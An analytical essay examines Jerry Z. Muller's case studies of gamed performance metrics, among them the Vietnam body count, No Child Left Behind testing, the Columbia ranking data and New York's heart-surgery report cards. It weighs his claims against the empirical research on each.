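# Jerry Z. Muller's case studies of gamed metrics in schools, medicine, policing, the military and business

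## Muller's argument and its first example, the Vietnam body count

In his short book *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the American historian Jerry Z. Muller examines what happens when organizations judge, pay and punish people by standardized numbers, which he calls metrics. Examples include a school's test scores, the death rate among a surgeon's patients and a bank clerk's tally of new accounts. Muller argues that people judged this way often work to improve the number instead of serving the purpose behind it. He supports this claim with brief chapters on schools, universities, medicine, policing, the military, business, and philanthropy and foreign aid.

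Muller studies European intellectual history and the history of capitalism. He came to the subject of metrics as chair of the history department at the Catholic University of America in Washington from 2009 to 2015. The university's accreditor wanted more metrics, and compiling them took up the department's time. Much of what the department compiled served no purpose and "was read by no one", Muller writes in a passage that opens the strategy+business review, *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*. He first made his argument in "The Costs of Accountability", a 2015 essay in The American Interest. The essay includes several of the book's examples, such as the No Child Left Behind school tests, heart surgeons who turn away risky patients, and the police chiefs behind *The Wire* who preferred easy arrests.

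### Metric fixation

The book's first chapter, which Barnes & Noble carries as *The Argument in a Nutshell*, gives the name "metric fixation" to three beliefs:

- Numbers that compare people's performance on standardized data can and should replace judgment, which comes from experience and talent.
- Publishing those numbers ensures that an institution is doing what it exists to do. This is what "accountability" has come to mean.
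- The best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to their measured performance, whether in money or in reputation.

The definition of metric fixation also requires that these beliefs *persist* despite the harm they do in practice. An employer who tied pay to a number and got exactly the hoped-for result would therefore not count as fixated. That is a fair way to define a vice, but because the definition excludes successes, collecting cases of metric fixation can't show how common failure is.

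Muller grants in his 2015 essay that standardized data are often better than personal judgment. For example, a doctor facing a rare disorder does better with criteria drawn from many cases than with a hunch. He writes that measuring is worthwhile if the thing measured is a reasonable proxy, something countable that stands in for what one wants to know. The essay's first example of a failed proxy is the body count, the tally of enemy dead that American forces kept in Vietnam.

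### Counting the dead

Gregory Daddis, then a serving US Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in his dissertation *No Sure Victory* (2009) that for much of the war the United States aimed for an independent, non-communist South Vietnam that could survive without American troops fighting for it. Maps could not show progress toward that aim. In Normandy in 1944, commanders could follow the ground taken and the divisions ashore, but Vietnam had no clear front line. A village that American troops had cleared in the morning might be paying taxes to the Vietcong, the southern communist insurgents, by night.

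So the army needed a proxy, and it drew one from its strategy. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, Washington told General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". To judge how near it was, they had to know the enemy's losses, so, as Westmoreland's intelligence chief put it, "enemy bodies had to be counted."

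Muller holds Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, responsible for bringing this style of measurement to the Pentagon. The essay in The American Interest follows McNamara's career from accountancy to a Harvard Business School professorship at 24, and then to the Ford Motor Company. *The War in Numbers*, a historical chapter on the war's statistics, adds that he worked on statistical management for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, and that he liked briefings full of figures and was startlingly good at remembering them. In Muller's telling, McNamara championed the body count as a reliable index of progress. McNamara's own defense was narrower. He wrote in his memoir, *In Retrospect*, that some things, such as honor and beauty, can't be counted, but "things you can count, you ought to count", and that deaths are one of them in a war of attrition. This is a decent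 answer given the strategy, but it leaves open whether attrition could ever have produced a South Vietnam that stood on its own.

It is unclear how much depended on McNamara personally. *The War in Numbers* suggests that a guerrilla war, with few crucial cities to capture, would have pushed the Americans toward statistics anyway. Daddis notes that armies had used casualties as a measure before, for instance at Verdun.

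The body count might have stayed a rough intelligence estimate if the people supplying it had had nothing to gain from a higher number. Jon Askonas (2017) explains in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that field officers generally held a command for six or twelve months, after which their superiors evaluated them. Rebuilding a district or winning support for its government took far longer. The body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise within a single tour, so careers depended on it and the stakes were high. Some officers sent men on unnecessary missions or counted the same dead twice. Both are examples of gaming, which means raising a number in ways that don't serve the purpose it stands for, or that damage it.

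Goal displacement, the slower harm, happens when people shift their effort from the real aim to the part of it that is measured. Askonas's worst case is Operation Speedy Express, led by Major General Julian Ewell, who was enthusiastic about body counts. His division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The operation undid years of work by the officials in charge of pacification, the effort to bring villages under government control. They were furious, but Ewell received a higher command.

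Even an honest count could mislead. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions fought the Vietcong's 9th Division northwest of Saigon. The Americans reported 1,016 enemy casualties, and the general in charge was delighted. But the Vietcong had stopped fighting after the first week of November and moved toward their bases in Cambodia. When the Americans left, Daddis writes, the Vietcong quietly came back, and their political hold on the province was unbroken.

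### What the generals said

The best-known evidence on the body count comes from a survey of generals. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity and published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. Frank Jones of the US Army War College, in a retrospective on the book, reports that 64 percent completed the questionnaire, or about 111 generals. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with friendly dead, a "misleading device to estimate progress".

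The generals' written comments are harsher than the percentages. One wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" from command, in a selection published in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet.

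This is good evidence for a survey. A response rate of 64 percent is high for a long questionnaire on a painful subject, and even if every general who didn't respond had disagreed, about 39 percent of the original 173 would still have called the counts often inflated. The respondents were also admitting a fault in their own army, which makes their answers more credible. But "often inflated" doesn't show by how much, and a general who distrusted the count may have had another division's numbers in mind. Muller writes that few generals in the field thought the body count valid and that many knew it to be exaggerated or an outright lie. Kinnard's 61 percent directly supports the second claim. The 55 percent is weaker support for the first, because it is a bare majority and concerns a related measure.

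### What later historians revise

Historians have since complicated the story in two ways, and both matter for what the case can teach.

The first concerns accuracy. Askonas, who draws mostly on Daddis, thinks the totals at headquarters were off by no more than fifteen or twenty percent. The largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessment was more controlled, while the padding came mainly from small infantry patrols. Uncounted deaths may have made up for some of the invented ones, since many communist soldiers died where Americans could not reach the bodies. This does not contradict the generals, because field reports could be dishonest, and corrosive for the officers who signed them, while the total was still roughly right. On this account, the graver mistake about the crossover point was that American planners badly underestimated the losses North Vietnam would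 accept and how far it could control them by declining to fight.

The second revision is that the body count was never the only measure. By Askonas's count, headquarters collected more than 180 metrics, from air sorties and road security to the loyalty of individual hamlets. Daddis blames the failure on this abundance. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and the command never agreed on a strategy they could use to decide which numbers mattered, so it "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing." When American troops entered Cambodia in 1970 and the enemy avoided battle, the army reported captured supplies instead. "We're not body counters on this operation", a brigade commander said. "We're cache counters." The reported supplies included fourteen million pounds of rice, though Daddis wonders whether anyone had actually weighed it.

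A hostile review of Daddis in Small Wars Journal, *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, objects that he discounts veterans' later testimony, and it still traces the body count and everything bad that followed to McNamara's crossover point. Faulty memory is not much of a concern with Kinnard's work, because he asked his questions within a decade of the events.

If Daddis is right, Vietnam is a weaker example of metric fixation than it first appears. Muller's account fits the incentives in the field almost perfectly, but it only partly fits the confusion at headquarters. Muller does predict that organizations will add more metrics when one proves inadequate, but officers with no reward at stake would still have been overwhelmed by 180 indicators if they had no agreed idea of what winning required.

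David Kilcullen, an Australian infantry officer turned political anthropologist, took up the same problem in Afghanistan. *COIN Metrics* (2010), a notice in Small Wars Journal on counterinsurgency (COIN), introduces his paper on what *not* to measure, which the journalist Tom Ricks thought amounted to a discussion of what works in such a war. One indicator Kilcullen does recommend is the market price of vegetables from outside the district. Farmers and drivers charge more when the roads are dangerous, so the price reflects security without any patrol having to report it. Thinking of this indicator takes local knowledge. Officers don't report the figure about themselves, which helps protect it from gaming, but if promotions came to depend on it, some commander would start subsidizing vegetables to lower the price.

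### Two laws and four ways to cheat a number

Muller takes the general pattern from two social scientists who, he says, arrived at it independently in 1975. Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both happened in Vietnam, where reports were padded and patrols pursued kills while pacification was put off. Muller gives Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, as "Any measure used for control is unreliable". Askonas uses the more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". He remarks that the body count would have stayed useful if headquarters had been able to collect it in total secrecy.

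Muller writes that anything people can measure and reward "will be gamed". This is a stronger claim than Campbell's, which treats distortion as a matter of degree. Under Campbell's law, a measure can be slightly distorted by pressure and still be useful, and much of the disagreement over Muller's cases is about how distorted the measures were.

Muller's second chapter lists the usual methods:

- **Creaming** means choosing the easy cases and avoiding the ones most likely to lower the score.
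- **Lowering standards** makes the same performance count for more. Colleges can raise graduation rates by making it easier to pass, and airlines can improve punctuality by scheduling longer flights.
- **Omitting or distorting data** leaves out inconvenient cases or reclassifies them until they vanish, as when police book a felony as a misdemeanor.
- **Cheating** is plain fabrication. Muller places it a step beyond gaming and expects more of it as the stakes rise.

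Counting one corpse twice is distortion, and inventing a body is cheating. Counting every corpse as an enemy soldier, a habit one veteran describes in Askonas's article, is closer to lowering the standard.

Muller argues that whether a metric is useful or harmful depends mostly on who uses it and for what purpose. In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) contrasts practitioners who study data to improve their own work with outsiders who use the same data to reward and punish. A police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send squad cars is using them to diagnose problems. If it promotes officers for a falling crime rate, some of them will stop recording crimes. Surgeons can learn from comparing their results with one another, as long as publication does not put their reputation and income at risk. The 2015 essay adds that measures work better when the people doing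 the job help to design them, and that measures used to decide jobs and pay will "almost invariably" invite manipulation or fraud.

### What kind of evidence the cases are

Muller assembled the case chapters from other people's books and articles, without doing fieldwork or running statistical tests. He describes the cases as "suggestive rather than definitive" and as concrete examples of recurring flaws, along with some successes. The economist Rolf Mueller (2018), in *Book Review*, found the selection eclectic and could not tell how Muller had made it. Mueller also thought the book paid so little attention to the benefits of metrics that some readers would take it for a case against measuring performance at all.

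Stefan Collini, a Cambridge literary scholar who is himself critical of performance targets, raised a related objection in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the book, as a brief introduction for general readers, does not engage with the large technical literature on metrics. Many specialists, he suggested, would probably give a more positive account of the subject, and might feel that Muller uses his examples to grab attention instead of asking whether more careful procedures would have prevented the damage.

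The objection is only partly fair, given Muller's stated aim. Well-chosen cases, such as the body count, can show that a certain kind of failure exists and how it comes about. But Muller also writes that pay for measured performance is "rarely effective" even in for-profit businesses, and a handful of failures cannot establish that. It would take studies that also count the schemes that worked. He is also wary of the reply that specialists are most likely to make, and lists the call for "more data and better measurement" among the habits of people fixated on metrics. That suspicion is reasonable toward an official defending a scheme that has already failed, but somebody still has to try a particular repair to find out whether it works.

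## School tests and university rankings

American schools offer a good test of Muller's argument because Congress imposed one scheme of targets and penalties on almost the whole country and economists measured the results. President George W. Bush signed the law, the No Child Left Behind Act, in January 2002. Texas had run a similar system while he was governor, and Deming (2016) describes it as the blueprint for the federal law.

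### How No Child Left Behind worked

Title I is the federal program that sends money to schools with many poor pupils. *Sec. 1111. State Plans*, which sets out the act's testing rules, required states that wanted this money to test every pupil in mathematics and reading each year from grade 3 to grade 8, and at least once in grades 10 to 12. Each state set its own standards and its own pass mark, which the law called "proficient".

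A school then had to make "adequate yearly progress", which meant that enough pupils had to pass in each subject, both across the school and among poor pupils, pupils with disabilities, pupils still learning English and each major racial and ethnic group. At least 95 percent of each group had to take the test. If one group fell short in one subject, the whole school could fail, unless the group was too small for reliable statistics or had cut its share of failing pupils by a tenth and improved on another indicator. The targets rose in equal steps until 2014, when every pupil was supposed to pass.

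The penalties also grew as a school kept missing its targets. After two years, a Title I school had to let its pupils transfer elsewhere in the district. After three, the district had to offer extra tutoring. After four, it had to take "corrective action", such as replacing staff or imposing a new curriculum. After five, it had to plan a restructuring, which could turn the school into a charter school or hand it to the state or a private company. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, by the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2009), puts the share of American public schools in Title I, and so subject to these penalties, at 54.4 percent in 2003–04. Some states threatened the other schools with similar penalties.

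According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*, the measure was mainly meant to find schools that were doing badly so they could first get more support and later face consequences. The law therefore used the same number to diagnose problems and to punish schools, the combination Muller warns against.

Muller's description of the law is close but not exact. In his essay in The American Interest, he describes states as testing science every year, along with mathematics and reading. The law required science tests only once in each of three grade spans, starting in 2007–08, and set annual pass-rate targets only for mathematics and reading. He also writes that teachers' "salaries and very jobs" depended on the scores. Districts could replace teachers at a failing school, but the federal penalties applied to schools and did not set anyone's pay. Muller softened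 the claim in the book, writing that raises and jobs "sometimes depend" on the scores, in a passage that Collini quotes in the London Review of Books.

### What a pass mark rewards

In a hypothetical class of 30, 18 pupils reach the pass mark of 50. If the teacher raises five pupils' scores from 48 to 52, the pass rate rises from 60 to 77 percent, but the class average rises by only 0.7 points. If the teacher instead raises the five weakest pupils' scores from 20 to 40, the average rises by 3.3 points and the pass rate stays the same. A school that needs a higher pass rate by spring therefore has a reason to concentrate on the five pupils just below the pass mark.

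Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, after it began to count under the new law, with earlier fifth-graders who had earned similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range did better than their predecessors, but the weakest did not, and the evidence of gains at the top was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found much the same pattern after Chicago introduced its own accountability scheme in 1996.

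Results elsewhere are less consistent. In a later version of their paper, Dee and Jacob (2010) cite a study of Washington State in which both the strongest and the weakest pupils did worse when their school faced sanctions, and a study of seven states in which the law generally raised scores, particularly among weaker pupils. The Chicago results show that schools can neglect the pupils furthest from the pass mark, but not that schools across the country did so.

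### Muller's charges

Muller first charges that teachers took time from history, social studies, art and music to drill pupils for the tests. In a 2006 report by the Center on Education Policy, which Dee and Jacob cite, 71 percent of school districts had cut elementary teaching time in at least one subject to make room for reading and mathematics. It is harder to establish whether pupils learned less as a result. Dee and Jacob checked science scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no penalties for schools. They found no significant change in grade 4 or grade 8, and could rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. These results are reassuring about science, but they don't show whether pupils learned less music or history.

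The second charge is that schools reclassified weak pupils as disabled to keep them out of the average, a form of creaming. If three failing pupils leave the class of 30 described above, its pass rate rises from 60 to 67 percent without any pupil learning more. Muller cites studies of Florida and Texas, both about state systems that predate the federal law.

For the Florida study, *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), Figlio and Getzler followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, during which the state introduced a new test for judging schools. Schools' results excluded the scores of pupils in most disability categories. After the state introduced the test, the chance that a pupil was in one of those categories rose by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 8.9 percent over the whole period. The 5.6-point rise probably overstates the test's effect,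 because the estimate doesn't control for time trends and classification was already rising among poor pupils before the test began.

The grade at which pupils were reclassified is better evidence. Scores first counted in fourth grade, and the move from third to fourth grade was the only step in elementary school at which reclassification as disabled rose significantly. Low-income pupils, who tend to score lower, accounted for the entire increase. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern.

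In Texas, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used the cutoffs in the state's school ratings to show that schools influenced which pupils were tested when a better rating was within reach. Deming and colleagues later followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. They found that the rating system made pupils more likely to finish college and raised their earnings at 25 in high schools that risked the lowest rating, but reduced the education and earnings of low-scoring pupils in schools trying for a higher rating.

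No Child Left Behind closed much of this loophole by counting pupils with disabilities both in the school's total and as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler expected some incentive to reclassify pupils to remain. Muller's essay presents reclassification as a consequence of the federal law, but the Florida and Texas studies cannot show that.

A third charge is that politicians lowered the pass mark. The statute allowed this by letting states revise their standards at any time. Dee and Jacob's estimates, based on studies that converted state pass marks to the NAEP scale, suggest that states new to accountability lowered the fourth-grade mathematics standard by 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, while states with older systems did not. But the estimates are very imprecise and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the charge is plausible but the size of any effect is unknown.

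The evidence for cheating is firmer. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) used Chicago test records from before the federal law to look for classrooms where scores rose sharply one year and fell the next, and where pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected the amount of cheating. Chicago then retested a selection of classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, but not in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

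Atlanta's cheating scandal happened under No Child Left Behind. Investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported in 2011 that they had found cheating on the 2009 state test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They implicated 178 educators, of whom 82 confessed. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former school district employees of racketeering. The federal law was only part of the pressure, because the city's school superintendent had added demanding targets of her own.

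Muller also writes that the law demoralized teachers and caused "a wave of early retirements". The essay supports this with two personal accounts by teachers, which can show that some teachers felt demoralized but not that many retired early.

### Did scores rise any faster?

These harms don't rule out gains in learning, but Muller writes in The American Interest that primary school scores rose only slightly, and "no more quickly than before the legislation was enacted". Two studies of national trends broadly support him. One found that fourth-graders' progress flattened after the law, and the other found that reading scores were flat while mathematics scores continued their earlier rise.

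National trends cannot isolate the law's effect, however, because much else changed in the same years, including the economy and how schools taught mathematics. A comparison group was difficult to find because the law covered every state. Dee and Jacob used the many states that already had similar systems of tests and penalties, where the law changed little. If accountability raised scores, they should have improved more after 2002 in the states that were new to it.

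They projected each group's earlier trend forward and measured how far later scores departed from it. They subtracted the departure in the experienced states from the departure in the new ones. In the simplest version, the law's effect by 2007 is the extra jump in the new states when the law arrived, plus five times their extra growth per year. Their preferred version also accounts for how many years each state had gone without accountability.

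On this preferred estimate, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points by 2007, or 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. The estimate for eighth-grade mathematics was 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though gains were clearer among low-income and Hispanic pupils. They found no reliable gain in fourth-grade reading, but they regard that result as uncertain because reading scores had varied too much before the law to project a trend with confidence.

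The result is more persuasive because the scores came from NAEP. Scores on a state test can rise because teachers have drilled the questions it often repeats, changed answers or kept weak pupils at home. Teachers have little reason to do this for NAEP, because no school gains or loses by its results. In earlier research on Chicago, Jacob found that scores on the city's high-stakes test rose after the city introduced accountability, but that younger pupils made no similar gains on a state test with lower stakes. Narrow drilling would also tend to help with only a few topics, whereas the fourth-grade gains on NAEP appeared in all five areas of mathematics, from 0.16 standard deviations in measurement to 0.26 in algebra.

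The weakest pupils did not lose out nationally either. Gains in fourth-grade mathematics were largest near the bottom of the range, which would be unlikely if schools had widely neglected pupils far below the pass mark. One weakness of the design is its assumption that nothing else happened after 2002 to favor the newly accountable states. Dee and Jacob checked poverty, household income and the share of pupils excluded from NAEP, and found no change that could explain the result. If the law also affected the comparison states, Dee and Jacob probably underestimated its effect.

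Muller's claim is therefore wrong about fourth-grade mathematics and roughly right about reading. His essay cites Dee and Jacob's published article only for a phrase about "the performance goals of the system" and does not mention their findings. This is a serious omission, because the charge of metric fixation depends on bad results, and supporters of testing could point to a good result in at least one subject.

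### After the law

The 2014 target was never realistic. By 2011 about half of American schools were missing their yearly goals, and from 2012 the Obama administration excused more than 40 states from the deadline. In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still test the same grades and publish results by group, but they set their own goals and choose most of the remedies. They must step in mainly at the lowest-performing 5 percent of Title I schools, high schools where a third or more of pupils fail to graduate, and schools where particular groups are struggling.

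The average eighth-grade NAEP score in mathematics then fell from 285 in 2013 to 282 in 2019 and 274 in 2024. The reading average fell from 268 to 263 to 258 in the same years. The pandemic explains part of this, but the decline had begun well before it.

Chad Aldeman, an education policy analyst, is among those who think weaker accountability is partly to blame. The timing fits, since scores started falling soon after the waivers began. The weakest pupils lost the most ground. Dee and Jacob had found some of the largest gains among these pupils, so they might be expected to lose the most when the pressure eased.

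Nat Malkus of the American Enterprise Institute argued in 2025 that the explanation must reach beyond schools, because adults' skills have fallen too. In an international survey, the average literacy score of Americans aged 16 to 65 dropped by 12 points between 2017 and 2023, and most of them had left school long before the law changed. The pattern across subjects is also a poor fit, since accountability had most clearly helped mathematics, but eighth-grade reading fell further before the pandemic. Weaker accountability may have hurt pupils' mathematics somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for a decline this broad. Because the waivers reached most states within a few years, researchers also lack the clear contrast between states that Dee and Jacob could use.

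### University rankings

The annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report* has high stakes for universities because applicants, donors and trustees all read it, even though no law punishes a university for falling. Muller's examples of gaming include law schools that admit weaker applicants as part-time or probationary students to keep these students' test scores out of the average. Some also give temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, who then count as employed.

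Muller is just as critical of official ratings. The Obama administration planned to grade colleges partly on their graduates' earnings, and he pointed out in The American Interest that a graduate who became a greeter at Walmart would score higher than a classmate who went to medical school. The administration dropped the single grade in 2015 and published the data instead.

Columbia University's case shows that a ranking can depend heavily on figures that nobody outside the university has checked. Columbia entered the *U.S. News* ranking at 18th in 1988 and had climbed to a tie for second by 2021. Early in 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an analysis of the data behind that rise. The university had reported that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus estimated from its course listings that the share was between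 63 and 67 percent. He also challenged its claims that every full-time faculty member held the highest degree in their field and that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction. The spending figure was more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton reported together, and it appeared to include the cost of treating patients at Columbia's medical center.

*U.S. News* withdrew Columbia's rank that July. In September the university admitted that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". Its new figures showed that 57 percent of classes had fewer than 20 students, a lower share than Thaddeus had estimated, and that 95.3 percent of faculty held the top degree. In the new ranking that month Columbia came 18th, the same rank it had started from. The fall does not reliably show how much the wrong figures had raised its rank, because Columbia had submitted no data that year and *U.S. News* had to rely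 on other sources. In 2023 the university stopped supplying data for the undergraduate ranking. In 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 22,000 former undergraduates, or about $400 each before legal fees.

It is still unclear whether anyone at Columbia meant to deceive. But most of the errors Thaddeus found favored the university, and an institution has little reason to look for mistakes that help it.

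In September 2023, *U.S. News* dropped class size, the share of faculty with top degrees, alumni giving and new students' high school class rank from its ranking, and gave more weight to graduation rates, particularly those of poorer students. Two of the figures that Columbia had to correct therefore no longer count. The ranking also began to include graduates' earnings, using federal data that leave out people who are still studying, so Muller's medical student would not lower a college's figure. Graduation rates are harder to protect from gaming, since a college can raise them without lowering its standards by turning away the applicants least likely to finish.

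## Surgeons' report cards and hospital targets

Heart surgeons can improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients, just as colleges can improve theirs by rejecting applicants. Muller argues that some surgeons did this once their results became public, and his main example is New York's report cards on bypass surgery. Economists have tested this claim on the records of more than a million patients, and much of the disagreement is about which patients to count.

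### What the states published

In a coronary bypass, a surgeon uses a length of vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in the arteries that feed the heart. New York began collecting results for the operation in 1989. The state's health department published death rates for each hospital in December 1990, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). It added figures for individual surgeons from 1992, and Pennsylvania published its first figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. New York's report on 1994 listed surgeons who had performed more than 200 bypasses over three years, according to *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (Cost Management for Cardiac Care, 1997).

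A raw death rate would penalize surgeons who accept the hardest cases. Both states therefore used risk adjustment, which corrects for how ill the patients were at the start. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains the method. Hospitals report about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age and kidney failure. A statistical model built on past cases uses them to estimate each patient's chance of dying, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths. The published score is then:

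risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

In 2015, six of the 36 bypass patients at University Hospital in Brooklyn died, a rate of 16.67 percent compared with the model's prediction of 2.06 percent. Given the statewide rate of 1.56 percent, the hospital's adjusted rate was 12.6 percent. It was the only one of 38 hospitals whose rate was significantly worse than the state's. Another hospital, with one death in 31 operations, had an adjusted rate of 4.75 percent, about three times the state average. But with so few operations, the margin of error ran from 0.06 to 26.44 percent, so the hospital may have been no worse than average.

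Risk adjustment also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose an average surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety have a 1 percent risk of dying from the operation. The other ten have a 15 percent risk, but the model's estimate is 10 percent because the state's form omits signs of frailty that the surgeon can see. Without the operation, 40 percent of these ten would die.

| | Surgeon operates on all 100 | Surgeon refuses the ten |
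|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Deaths the model expects | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| Deaths among all 100 patients | 2.4 | 0.9 + 4.0 = 4.9 |

By refusing the ten, the surgeon goes from looking 26 percent worse than average to looking exactly average, while deaths among the hundred patients roughly double. This is creaming, and it improves the surgeon's score because the model underestimates the ten patients' risk. If the model had put their risk at 15 percent, the ratio would be 1.0 whether or not the surgeon operated on them. Dranove and colleagues point out that a cautious surgeon might refuse them even then. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public list and ruin a reputation, while equally good luck brings a much smaller benefit.

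### What happened to heart attack patients

Earlier studies of the report cards had looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, and surgeons have some choice over who those patients are. Dranove and colleagues also studied heart attack patients, whom doctors could not easily select because a heart attack is an emergency and hospitals almost always admit people who arrive with one. Some of these patients go on to need a bypass.

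The data came from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, and covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. Dranove and colleagues compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with the change in other states over the same years. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

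Bypass surgery shifted toward healthier patients. Between 1990 and 1994, spending on bypass patients before their surgery fell by 7 percent in the two states and barely changed in the rest of the country. Spending on heart attack patients before their heart attacks rose by similar amounts everywhere, so the population had not become healthier. Heart attack patients in the two states also became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 percent. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack.

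Patients also sorted themselves among hospitals as supporters of report cards had hoped. Teaching hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania began to receive sicker heart attack patients, while the mix of patients at other hospitals hardly changed. Dranove and colleagues treat teaching hospitals as a rough proxy for high quality. Very sick patients probably gain the most from a good hospital.

Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in the hospital in the year before their heart attack, still did worse overall. Compared with the effect on healthier patients, the report cards raised their rate of readmission for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points (the rate for all heart attack patients was 9.4 percent). They raised the rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points (the overall rate was 5.5 percent). Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.82 points under one assumption about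 when New York's reports took effect, but the rise was not significant under the other. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

Yet in the same Medicare records, the death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. The report cards would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only people who had the operation. Among all heart attack patients, the estimated death rate rose by 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33 percent, although the evidence for that rise is statistically marginal. Dranove and colleagues attribute the contrast to the shift toward healthier patients, which would lower deaths after surgery even if nobody's care improved.

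The results only partly match Muller's account of surgeons refusing to operate. In a comparison with all other states, the sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, but less likely to have angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Their bypass rate clearly fell, by about one percentage point, only in a comparison with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals became more cautious about every invasive treatment for very sick patients. That is plausible, but the link is looser than in the worked example. The study also covers only two states with report cards and at most the first four years, so some other change in those states' heart care could account for part of the result.

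More direct support for the charge comes from a 1996 survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept healthier patients for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill. Surgeons had little reason to claim falsely that they were accepting healthier patients, although the survey can't show how many patients went without an operation they needed.

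### Whether publication saved lives

The case for the report cards begins with a large fall in deaths among New York's bypass patients. Edward Hannan and colleagues studied these patients from 1989 to 1992 and divided the hospitals into three groups. According to the summary in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 7.12 to 2.77 percent in the group with the highest rates, and from 2.72 to 2.19 percent in the group with the lowest. Some of the improvement at the worst hospitals would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

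Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) compared New York with the rest of the country in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*. Among Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent in New York between 1987 and 1992, and by 19 percent nationally. They concluded that the program might improve results without reducing access to surgery but warned, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, that the data left out younger patients and ended in 1992. These death rates also cover only people who had the operation, a limitation that Dranove and colleagues later tried to overcome.

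Massachusetts is a closer comparison. It had no statewide reporting of surgical results, but Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that its risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 42 percent between 1990 and 1994. New York's had fallen by 41 percent after its program began. Surgery was improving in many places, so the report cards can't account for all of New York's decline, and perhaps not for most of it.

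If the report cards did help, patients' choices were probably not the reason. A study of New York from 1989 to 2002 found that patients who picked a top-rated hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. But its author Ashish Jha said in a Commonwealth Fund report that there was "no real evidence" that patients used the ratings. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession, which could save lives even if patients didn't read the report cards.

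Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of public reporting in health care. Fourteen found a benefit, nine found no significant effect, three were mixed, and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm. In the ten studies of mortality that could be pooled, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with public reporting. This average is a weak basis for policy, because the individual results varied widely and they rated the quality of the evidence as low. Many of the studies compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, during a period when medicine was improving anyway.

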